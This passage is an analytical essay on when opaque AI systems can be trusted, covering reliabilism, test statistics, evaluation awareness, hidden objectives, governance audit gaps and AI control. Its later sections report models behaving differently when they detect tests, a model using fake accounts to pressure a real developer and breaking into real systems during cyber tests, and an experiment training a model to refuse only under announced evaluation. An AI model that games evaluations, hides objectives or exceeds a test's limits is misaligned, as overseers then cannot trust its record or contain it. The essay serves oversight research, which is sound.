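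Machine learning could make this much faster. The telescope observes for about a week a year, and analysis already lags far behind. An image from data collected in 2018 came out in 2024. Planned expansions would increase observations to about three months a year and later to the whole year.

Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method:

1. Its training data cover a wide range of realistic possibilities.
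2. Researchers keep track of biases that the data or their own design choices may introduce.
3. They test the method in a domain they have already explored by other means.
4. Its results agree with those of independent methods.

The first two always apply. Together with the third, they are enough for familiar work, such as taking new images of the same black holes at the same resolution. When scientists go beyond what they have already explored, they also need the fourth.

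One example shows how a model can fail when its training data are too narrow. Researchers trained a neural network on simulated galaxies, and it could estimate how much matter a universe contains to within about 10% from a single galaxy. But a model trained on galaxies from one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and because the network was opaque, nobody could easily find out why.

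A search for asteroids in images from the Hubble Space Telescope went better. More than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used their work to train a classifier. The classifier then found 2,487 possible new trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the scientists did not need to know how the classifier worked. The figures support this, but almost a third of the classifier's finds went unconfirmed, so it was far from reliable on its own. The scientists could trust the final list because they had checked it. Their checks would not reveal trails the classifier had missed, but that hardly matters if the aim is to find more asteroids than before.

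The opacity of the physics simulations troubled Doboszewski and Elder most. Astronomers compared simulations of the gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, with 11 facts from observations. None of the standard models matched all 11. When astronomers left out the two facts about how the source varies over time, two of these models matched the remaining nine in every version of the test. Six less conventional models matched everything at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran longer simulations.

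The astronomers wrote the equations themselves, but they cannot trace the mismatch between their models and the observations to a particular assumption. The models may leave out some physics, one of the observations may be wrong, or the calculations may be too imprecise. For the black hole in M87, by contrast, a clear group of models fits the observations.

This matters for machine learning because some methods learn from the simulations. PRIMO, for example, learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots and produced an image of the M87 black hole about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO does not use a deep neural network, and its algorithm is fairly easy to understand. But if the simulations are wrong about a black hole, its images may be wrong too. PRIMO also relies on earlier measurements of the black hole's mass, so its agreement with earlier results is weaker evidence than it seems. Doboszewski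 and Elder therefore do not trust the extra detail in its images.

The case supports trusting an opaque method that works, as long as people can check it. It also shows that reliabilism stops helping once astronomers know that their simulations fail, because they cannot work out from a record of results which assumption to change. They need to understand the models better to do that.

### Do the conditions hold for an AI agent?

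A general-purpose AI agent, which may fix software and compare suppliers on the same day, meets the four conditions less well than the imaging methods do.

| Condition | Black hole imaging | General-purpose AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Varied training data | Astronomers can include discs and crescents as well as rings | The data are extremely varied, but nobody can list the situations the agent will meet |
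| Tracking bias | Researchers know which physical assumptions went into the simulations | Developers can measure the biases they think of, but training may introduce others |
| Tests in familiar territory | A new method can try to reproduce earlier images | Developers can use tasks with known answers, such as bugs that programmers have already fixed |
| Agreement with independent methods | Several algorithms can work from the same data | Some tasks allow it, but for many nobody has a second method |

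Good results on familiar tasks may not carry over even to similar ones. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks. But on one complex management task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those who did not.

People often have no independent check on an agent's work because they use the agent to avoid doing the work another way. If an agent writes a report on which of 200 suppliers is most dependable, its user probably has no second report to compare it with. The user could ask another AI model, but it may have learned the same mistakes from similar data. If two methods each fail independently in one case out of 100, both will fail in only one case out of 10,000, but if they always fail on the same cases, both will fail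 in one case out of 100 and the second won't help catch the first's errors.

Some of an agent's work has good independent checks. A proof checker can verify its mathematics, and an accountant can compare its bookkeeping with the bank's records. Doboszewski and Elder's optimism applies much better to this kind of work than to the report on suppliers. They also point out that a biased result in astronomy is unlikely to harm anyone seriously. Astronomers can compare several images before publishing one, whereas an agent may send money before anyone checks its reasoning.

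### Rare but grave errors

Humphreys, who introduced the idea of essential opacity, argued in a 2020 talk that reliabilism is the wrong theory for neural networks. A process can be almost always right and still make an error so bad that people should stop regarding it as a source of knowledge. He called such errors "statistically insignificant but serious errors". For example, a face-recognition program may have an excellent record and then place an innocent person at a crime scene.

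*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) uses the European rocket Ariane 5 to illustrate the problem. On its first flight, in 1996, the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance system had tried to store a number related to horizontal speed that exceeded 32,767, the largest value the format could hold. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked on every flight. One failure barely changed the software's overall success rate, but continuing to call the software reliable would have been absurd.

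Durán's reply depends on what caused the error:

- **Bad luck.** If an error is random, people may still be justified in regarding the process as reliable. To find out, they can run it again under similar conditions. If the same grave error returns, it is probably systematic.
- **Changed conditions.** A face-recognition program designed for uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks. Users should then suspend their trust until the masks come off or developers adapt the program.
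- **The wrong evidence of reliability.** If better evidence of reliability becomes available and undermines the old, people have to accept it. For example, they should stop judging the criminal-face network by its accuracy and ask whether it reflects any sound theory of crime.
- **Missing evidence.** A program called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient as misusing drugs because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Nobody had considered this possibility when judging the program reliable. Durán's remedy is for doctors and researchers to debate such outputs and check the important ones, such as by looking at the patient's history.

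Durán admits that these measures will probably not cover every case. He also thinks Humphreys's standard is too strict, because every algorithm makes errors, some of them serious.

Durán is right that one error should not always end people's trust. But his reply mostly concerns what people should believe after an error, and overseers also have to prevent the first one, because some errors, like the failed launch of Ariane 5, can't be undone. He responds that engineers in such cases relied on the wrong evidence of reliability. That is true, but it would have helped only if they had noticed before the launch.

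Random errors can still do harm. Suppose a program recommends a lethal dose at random in one of every 10,000 runs. A doctor who reran it after an error would almost certainly get a safe dose, and might dismiss the error as bad luck. If hospitals used the program for a million patients and nobody checked the doses, about 100 patients would receive a lethal one.

Humphreys's point can be put in terms of expected harm. A payment system that makes a $10 error in one of every 100 payments has an average error cost of 10 cents per payment. A system that makes a $1 million error in one of every 10,000 payments is right more often, but its errors cost an average of $100 per payment. An overseer therefore needs a separate limit for the worst errors and has to find out whether the system stays below it.

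### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that it passes n independent tests without a failure. The probability of this is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, one sets this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

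p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, for example, one can be 95% confident that the system fails at most about 1% of the time. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. The table shows how many tests it takes to establish lower limits on the failure rate, and how many failures a system at each limit would produce if people used it a billion times a day.

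| Highest failure rate | Tests needed, with no failures | Possible failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

The last column is an upper limit. The system may never fail, but the tests cannot show that. If a person needed ten minutes to judge each result, 3 million tests would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. If the system failed once, the same limit would require about 4.7 million tests.

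The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* mentions a condition on knowledge called sensitivity, under which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. This helps explain why small test sets are weak evidence. A model that fails once in a million uses will pass a set of 300 tests 99.97% of the time. An overseer who infers from those tests that the model never fails would have believed this whether or not it was true.

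The calculation also rests on assumptions that are hard to satisfy:

- **The tests are independent.** If testers produce 3 million questions by changing the names and numbers in 1,000 templates, the model may pass or fail all versions of a template together. In the worst case they have done only 1,000 independent tests, and the limit is 0.3%.
- **The conditions are the same as in use.** Ariane 4's flights were poor evidence about a rocket that flew differently. For language models, users may also search deliberately for prompts that cause failures, developers may release a new version, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.
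- **The testers notice every failure.** If they miss half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft, asks which cases people should use to measure reliability. The answer is fairly obvious for a fuel gauge, but for a general-purpose agent it depends on what people will ask it to do in the future.

Monitoring a system after release avoids some of these problems, because real use provides billions of cases under the right conditions. But the failures also happen in real use, which is acceptable when the system makes a spelling mistake but not when it helps someone with a biological weapon.

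The results partly support premise 1, but it is false as a general claim. When failures do little harm and are easy to notice, tests and monitoring can be enough, and the overseer does not need to know all the relevant elements of the process. But it may be impossible to run enough tests if even one failure in a million uses would be unacceptable, and the overseer then needs some other kind of evidence.

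Knowing how a system works can make it possible to predict a failure before it happens. Anyone who knew how fast Ariane 5 would fly and that its guidance software could not store numbers above 32,767 could have predicted the failure without a launch. Kästner and Crook's case for understanding how a system functions as a whole is strongest for failures like this, which are too rare or too costly to find by testing. But even here, the engineers would have needed only one or two facts about the software, far less than premise 1 requires.

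### Reasons to believe that a system is reliable

A system can be reliable without anyone having good reason to think so. An overseer who blindly trusts such a system is lucky, but isn't doing the job well. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that people who answer for a decision need reasons they can give to others. They think that Durán and Formanek, who already ask scientists for such reasons, pay too little attention to who is using the system and for what.

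Their example is a robot that helps the police explore dangerous places, such as a suspected bomb laboratory. Its screen may label an object "door, 100%". A developer knows that the program can still be wrong, but an inexperienced officer may take the label as certain. The robot also maps radiation, but its developers designed the map for radiation from solid objects. In a contaminated laboratory the radiation may come from elsewhere, and an officer who does not know this could walk into danger. The same output can lead one person to a reliable belief and another to an unreliable one, so overseers have to test the people together with the machine.

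Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required level of reliability rises with the stakes. Someone who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays can reasonably wait until Saturday if missing their deadline would mean a small fine at worst. If missing it would be disastrous, they should check the opening hours. Similarly, a program that is reliable enough to suggest films may not be reliable enough to detect radiation.

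Most users cannot assess a system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. They think certifiers need a description of the system's main parts, how these work together, the problems its developers expect, and what they have done about them. Without this, certifiers would have little idea what kinds of error to look for. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, likewise lists the need to consider a system's internal features among the theory's main challenges. Requiring such a description is a substantial concession to people who want more transparency, although the description is far from a full account of how a neural network works.

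### Criteria for deploying a system that nobody fully understands

Konrad and colleagues propose criteria that do not depend on explaining a model's internals. They compare AI with surgery. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains make decisions, but only after years of training and exams. Afterwards, others monitor their results, patients can sue, and authorities can withdraw their licences. For an AI system, Konrad and colleagues want six things in place:

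- permission for a specific use, instead of for the model in general
- an independent way to check its outputs
- monitoring after release
- a named person or organisation that answers for it
- a way for the people it affects to get reasons and appeal
- conditions, set in advance, for restricting or withdrawing it

Each criterion gets a 1 if the deployer meets it and documents this well enough, and a 0 otherwise. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores. If a hospital's AI system met every criterion except monitoring, its average would be 0.83 but its result would be 0, and the hospital could not use it. Many medical devices might fail on monitoring. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved, in which only 62 had documents that included a forward-looking study of how the device performed after release.

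The rule is useful because it prevents a developer from making up for a missing safeguard with a high test score. But someone still has to decide what qualifies for a 1. An independent check that catches 99% of errors might be good enough for a program that sorts job applications into folders but inadequate for one that controls a power station.

The comparison with surgeons also has a limit, because a surgeon with a bad habit can harm only the patients in one operating theatre at a time, whereas copies of an AI model can make the same mistake in thousands of hospitals on the same day, before anyone has time to withdraw permission. The conditions for withdrawing permission therefore matter more for AI, and the same risk is a reason to start with a small number of users.

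Konrad and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can approve a general-purpose model for one use at a time. They reply that a model with many abilities does not need permission to use all of them everywhere. A company might let an agent draft letters but not diagnose patients. Approving uses separately works less well if the agent decides how to carry out a broad instruction, because it may move into a task that nobody has approved. The company would then have to restrict the agent's tools and permissions as well as its instructions.

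Another objection is that some work cannot be checked independently. Konrad and colleagues accept this and conclude that AI should not make consequential decisions in such work on its own, though it may advise a person who is accountable for the result. That person still needs some way to tell good advice from bad. Konrad and colleagues also accept that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect a hidden, deceptive objective, and that overseers need such evidence wherever no other evidence is reliable.

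## Why good test results may not rule out hidden aims

An AI model may behave well in a test because something in its input indicates that it is being tested, and then behave differently once people start using it. By contrast, a climate simulation does the same kind of calculation whether scientists are comparing it with past temperatures or forecasting future ones, and the algorithms that turn telescope data into pictures of black holes work the same way on practice data and real data. These methods can go wrong in new conditions, but never because a test has ended.

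Ordinary software has also been built to behave differently during tests. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and to turn their pollution controls fully on only while a test was running. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that program on purpose, and an investigator could find it in the code. A language model might learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it, and investigators couldn't find it by reading the code.

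Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines a model as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on anything correlated with the test, such as how the questions are formatted, even if the model has no idea what a test is. One model might refuse dangerous requests only when they look like the neatly written ones in its training data. Another might behave well in tests because this serves a hidden objective, a goal that its developers did not intend and do not know about. Testers who see only good behaviour cannot tell these two models from each other or from one that behaves well everywhere.

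### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a model has a hidden objective (H) or not (N), and the model has just passed a set of tests (T). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives

P(H | T) / P(N | T) = P(H) / P(N) × P(T | H) / P(T | N).

The left side is the odds of a hidden objective after the tests, and P(H) / P(N) is the odds before them. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability that a model with a hidden objective passes divided by the probability that a model without one passes. If these probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and a pass should not change the overseer's estimate of the odds.

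The ratio will rarely be exactly 1. Suppose the overseer initially sees a 10% chance of a hidden objective, and a model without one would be certain to pass.

| Chance that a model with a hidden objective would pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a hidden objective after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1% |

A clean test record can be almost worthless or very reassuring, depending on how likely a model with a hidden objective would be to produce the same record. The overseer cannot determine that probability from the record alone, because it depends on how well such a model could conceal its objective and how hard it would try.

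More tests of the same kind add less evidence than independent tests would, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the rest. Ten independent tests with a ratio of 0.9 each would together reduce the 10% to 3.7%. But suppose there is a 90% chance that a model with a hidden objective would recognise every test of this kind, and a 10% chance that it would recognise none of them and eventually fail. Then even a million passes leave the ratio at about 0.9 and the chance of a hidden objective at 9.1%. The rule from the previous section, that about 3 million passes limit the failure rate to one in a million, does not help here because it holds only if the tests resemble real use.

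A failed test can be much more informative than a passed one. Suppose a model with a hidden objective fails 10% of the time, and a model without one fails 1% of the time because it misunderstands the task. If the chance of a hidden objective is 10% before the test, a pass lowers it to 9.2% and a failure raises it to 53%.

### The non-identifiability result

Statisticians call a property identifiable if different values of it always lead to different patterns of data. Santos-Grueiro proved that a model's real aims are not identifiable from behavioural tests under three assumptions:

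- **Finite testing.** Testers observe the model in a limited set of situations and see only what it does.
- **Conditional behaviour.** A model can make its behaviour depend on cues that are correlated with the test.
- **Hidden differences.** At least two possible models behave identically in every situation the testers observe, but differently in some other situation.

Any given test record is therefore equally likely from either model, so the testers cannot use the results to determine which model they have, however they analyze them.

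The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption of hidden differences. It would hold even for models that never react to being tested, since any finite set of tests leaves some situations out. Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse because it gives a reason to expect that behaviour will differ in the very situations the tests leave out.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the result with simulated agents that must cross a 10-by-10 grid without stepping on lava. In the test version, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In the version that represents real use, they appear only half the time. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another follows the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and takes a risky shortcut otherwise. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the shortcut-taker 0.008%. In simulated use, the careful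 agent failed 0.024% of the time and the shortcut-taker 48.4%.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output a label meaning "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and a label meaning "comply" when they announced ordinary use. After about 1,500 examples, it chose correctly every time, as long as the announcement used the same words as in training. When he rephrased the announcements, the model chose correctly in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in two-thirds of cases it produced no valid label. So it had learned to react to certain phrases, not to tests in general.

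Some people doubt that a model would learn to behave differently during tests, because training favours simple solutions and separate test behaviour would be needlessly complicated. Santos-Grueiro thinks his experiment undermines this objection, because standard training easily produced such behaviour. But he gave the model examples of exactly the behaviour he wanted, so the experiment is good evidence that a language model can learn it, but weak evidence about how often one learns it by accident.

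For overseers, the most useful part of the paper may be a limit on how much a model's behaviour can change between tests and use:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability that the model does any particular thing. I measures how much information the model's input contains about whether the model is being tested, assuming that tests and real uses are equally common. If I is 0, the input contains no such information, and the model has to behave the same way in tests and in real use.

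Suppose a model's clues let it guess correctly 55% of the time whether it is being tested. I is then about 0.005, so V is at most about 0.1. A model that never did some harmful thing in tests might still do it in up to 10% of real uses. To lower that limit to one in a million, testers would have to keep the model from guessing correctly more than 50.00005% of the time, and confirming this would take trillions of trials. The formula therefore gives testers a good reason to make tests realistic, but it cannot justify much confidence that a model won't take rare and disastrous actions.

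### What laws ask for and what outsiders can check

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments are starting to rely on claims that test results cannot support. They distinguish four kinds of claim about a model:

| Claim | Is behavioural evidence enough? | Is evidence from inside the model necessary? |
|---|---|---|
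| Its bias or its sensitivity to changed inputs stays within set limits | Yes | No |
| It has a certain capability | Yes | No |
| It has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| It does not deceive people | No | Yes |

The row about capabilities is the easiest to accept, but it covers only evidence that a model has a capability. A model that fails a test may have done badly on purpose, so Seth and Sankarapu include limits on catastrophic capabilities among the claims that testing cannot establish.

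Their "yes" for bias is more doubtful. If a hiring program could recognise a bias test, it might treat men and women equally only during the test, and Santos-Grueiro's result would apply too. Behavioural evidence is usually enough for a hiring program because its owner can also examine thousands of its real decisions and correct the unfair ones. An overseer cannot wait for such evidence if the feared event is a single catastrophe.

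Seth and Sankarapu then surveyed 21 governance instruments, including laws, voluntary standards and one vetoed bill. For each, they compared the model access needed to check the required claims with the access that independent evaluators such as AISI and METR normally get. They call the difference the "audit gap". They coded an instrument green if outsiders can routinely check its claims, amber if outsiders could partly check them under special access agreements, and red if the necessary access is not available at scale.

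Three instruments were rated red: the parts of the EU's AI Act that include its human oversight rules, California's SB-53, and SB-1047, the vetoed bill that SB-53 replaced. Sixteen were amber. Singapore's AI Verify scheme did best, with a mix of green and amber, because it mostly covers measurable properties, such as bias and resistance to changed inputs. The remaining entry, a United Nations resolution, received no colour.

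These codes depend heavily on judgement, as Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge. They work at Lexsi Labs, an AI research lab, and argue for giving evaluators more evidence from inside models. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts and took the rest from secondary sources. Their coding of SB-53 shows how much depends on how they read a law. They list the same kinds of evidence for it as for South Korea's AI law, but they coded South Korea's law amber and SB-53 red because they take SB-53 to presuppose that developers can show the absence of hidden objectives. By their own account, SB-53 explicitly requires developers to report how they assess catastrophic risks and to give prompt notice of serious incidents. Developers can do both without proving anything about a model's aims.

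Seth and Sankarapu therefore make a better case about evidence than about law. Even if no statute literally requires proof that a model has no hidden objective, officials may treat a good safety report as that proof. They propose, among other things, that laws spell out what behavioural tests can and cannot establish.

Access to a company's internal information does not entirely close the gap either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared a great deal of confidential information with the evaluators but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who investigates AI risks at METR but writes in a personal capacity,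 thinks that most of what companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is too vague to verify or disprove. She would like outside investigators to start by producing new evidence.

### Signs of evaluation awareness in 2026

There is evidence that evaluation awareness occurs in practice. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model in November 2026, reported increased signs that the model knew when it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Reading a model's chain of thought is one way to look for such signs, but AISI reported in December that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

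Testers still catch serious misbehaviour. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A model that behaves like this in a test either doesn't recognise the test or isn't hiding much.

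In the follow-up, Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. But according to XenoSpectrum, the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because training has improved or because they were aware of the evaluation. Both explanations predict the same good results, so repeating the tests would not settle the question. Testers would need a task for which the explanations predict different behaviour, such as one that gives the model much less reason to suspect a test.

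A model that mistakes a real situation for a test may also behave worse, doing things it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Tests can therefore give the wrong idea of how a model behaves in use, though not always by making it look better than it is.

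### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argues in its August report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or habits that conflict with what their developers intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

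Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

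When a model's aims are uncertain, it is reasonable to judge it by what it is able to do. A model can do serious damage through a hidden objective only if it has the objective and is able to act on it. If testers can show that it lacks the ability, they do not have to determine its aims. However, this argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

It may already be getting harder to show that a model lacks dangerous abilities. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's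 Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Can overseers test the ability to conceal?

To hide an objective through months of testing, a model would have to recognise tests, behave well in all of them and leave no trace of why it did so. Developers can try to measure these abilities. Much of Anthropic's case rests on its claim that "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities that would let them deliberately undermine evaluation and supervision. If that is true, a model with a hidden objective would probably have revealed it by now, so a clean record is strong evidence that a model has none. The claim puts Anthropic's models near the bottom row of the table of likelihood ratios.

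Only a model already skilled at concealment could successfully hide that skill, and earlier, less skilled models would probably have made mistakes that people noticed. So developers who test every new model, and find no clumsy attempts at concealment in the weaker ones, have some reason to think that the latest model is not an expert at it. That reason is weaker if abilities improve in large jumps. Anthropic also lists this as a limitation, warning that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

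Developers can also check their testers by training a hidden objective into a model and seeing whether people who haven't been told the objective can find it. If testers using only behavioural methods miss the objective in 30 of 100 such models, that suggests a model with a hidden objective has a 30% chance of passing. A weakness of these exercises is that a planted objective may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if, over the next few years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the models.

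### Can testers make the tests more realistic?

Road measurements exposed the emissions cheating in Volkswagen's cars because the software did not detect that the cars were being tested. AI developers can similarly build tests from real tasks or review samples of what a model did in actual use. Santos-Grueiro's formula supports this approach.

This works best for everyday behaviour. A developer can check whether a model flatters its users by looking at real conversations. It is much harder to find out what a model would do with a real chance to take over its developer's computers, because nobody should give it that chance. A fake chance may not be convincing, and a test that is too realistic can have effects outside the test. In the AISI incident, internet access made the exercise more lifelike but also let the model affect people outside it. AISI has since stopped giving models internet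 access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

### What training and incentives reveal

The probability that a model has a hidden objective after a test depends on the prior probability as well as the test's likelihood ratio. If an overseer has good reason to think that only one model in 10,000 would develop a hidden objective, an uninformative test leaves the probability at one in 10,000, which may be low enough. Such reasons can come from how a model was trained. For example, Anthropic argues that its training methods are somewhat unlikely to have produced misalignment that is both widespread and unknown.

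Training records can also be evidence against a model. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists problems that Anthropic disclosed. In one, a production training run trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. In another, graders' judgments had influenced models' written reasoning. A model may then learn to write reasoning that graders like, which makes the reasoning less useful as evidence of its aims.

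Training can both discourage and encourage hidden aims. Companies do not reward their models for having secret goals, and a model that does what people want has nothing to conceal. But companies do reward good behaviour in situations that resemble tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to do well on the benchmarks companies use to measure safety. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often training produces hidden objectives, so "one in 10,000" would be a guess.

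### How far the argument reaches

The non-identifiability result is compatible with hidden objectives being extremely rare. Santos-Grueiro says that good behaviour does not imply deception, and that testing remains essential for measuring abilities and finding faults. Similarly, most accountants are honest, but an employer cannot prove that a new one has no plan to steal, so the employer limits what the accountant can do alone and has someone else check the books.

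Overseers can treat an AI model in a similar way, by choosing permissions and checks that would keep the risk low even if the model were misaligned. Researchers call this approach AI control. Seth and Sankarapu object that it does not answer questions about the model itself, which laws often require someone to answer. But that can be an advantage for someone who has to prevent harm, because a model that can only suggest edits to a document cannot do much damage whatever its aims are. Control is harder when a company wants an agent to run its computer systems, because the agent needs permissions that would also let it do serious damage.

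The argument is strongest when a model's failure could be catastrophic, nobody can restrict the model enough to prevent this, and it may be able to recognise tests. Its overseers then need more than good test results. They also need to know whether anything inside the model responds to signs of a test and changes what the model does. They do not need to know every relevant element of its computation, which premise 1 of the opacity argument requires.

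Santos-Grueiro shows that two models that give identical answers in every test may still have different activations, which an overseer could use to tell them apart. He does not claim that present methods are good enough for this. An overseer also has only one model to examine, not an honest and a dishonest version to compare, and so has to know beforehand what a hidden objective would look like inside the model.

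## When a less detailed explanation is enough

To find out whether a model reacts to signs of a test, an overseer needs to know something about what happens inside it, but probably not the value of every weight. Philosophers of science have long asked how much an explanation can leave out, and one of their best-known examples is a peg that does not fit into a hole.

### The square peg and the round hole

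In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a board with a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A square peg slightly less than an inch across goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the peg and the board are rigid and the peg measures about 1.4 inches from corner to corner.

With enough computing power, a physicist could reach the same result by calculating it from the position of every atom. Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, quotes Putnam's "logical point" that a description of a system's particles may not explain the system's behaviour, even if one can deduce the behaviour from it.

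The physicist's calculation would apply only to one particular peg. If someone replaced the wooden peg with a steel one, the physicist would have to start again, although nothing that matters to the fit has changed. The explanation based on shape covers both pegs, and it also suggests filing down the corners to make the peg fit.

Putnam was arguing against reductionism, the view that the laws of psychology and sociology ultimately reduce to those of particle physics. Lugg disputes some of his arguments, but we can accept that the peg's shape explains why it gets stuck without deciding whether psychology reduces to physics. Like the physicist, a developer who has recorded every activation in a neural network can calculate the output but may not be able to explain it.

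### Why leaving out detail can improve an explanation

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. If we explain this with "because it was scarlet", a listener may think she would have ignored a crimson one. "Because it was red" is better. "Because it was coloured" is too broad, since she would not have pecked at a blue target. Yablo concluded that causes should be proportional to their effects, neither too specific nor too general. In *Superproportionality and mind-body relations* (2001), he used this principle to defend the idea that thoughts can cause actions, even though every thought depends on detailed events in the brain.

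Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, distinguishes two ways a causal claim can go wrong. It may describe a dependence that does not exist, which he calls falsity, or leave out one that does, which he calls omission. Suppose a program rejects all loan applicants under 25. If the bank tells a 23-year-old that she was rejected for being 23, she may apply again when she turns 24 and be rejected again, because the bank did not say that 24 is also too young. If the bank tells her that she was rejected for being under 40, that is false, because the program would have accepted her at 30.

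Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober object that a very specific causal claim can still be true. In their example, a quantity Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3, it seems wrong to deny that this caused Y to be 6 just because 22 would have done the same. Woodward agrees, and treats proportionality as a virtue that causal claims can have in different degrees.

Proportionality allows people to talk about "red", but it does not show that a complete list of shades, with Sophie's response to each, is a worse explanation, because the list would not omit any dependence either. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that philosophers who want to defend higher-level causes should not rely on proportionality at all. This problem hardly matters in practice for pegs and pigeons, because nobody has a complete description of the atoms. But developers do have a complete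 description of a neural network. Their reason for preferring a coarse-grained explanation has to be that people can use it to predict and change what the network does, while they can do very little with a list of billions of numbers.

Michael Strevens, another philosopher, proposed a procedure for deciding what an explanation can leave out. It starts with a causal account detailed enough to guarantee that the event happens, then removes details or makes them less precise for as long as the account still guarantees the event. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference. For example, if a ball broke a window, the explanation can omit the ball's colour and replace its exact weight and speed with "heavy and fast enough". Which details make a difference depends on what one is trying to explain. If someone asks why the window broke into exactly 43 pieces, the explanation may have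 to include the ball's exact speed.

Drawing on work by Carl Craver and William Bechtel on mechanisms in biology, Williams and colleagues think that researchers should judge a division of a neural network into parts by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. The best division for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best for detecting deception. Interpretability researchers who talk of "carving neural networks at their joints" seem to assume instead that each network has one correct division.

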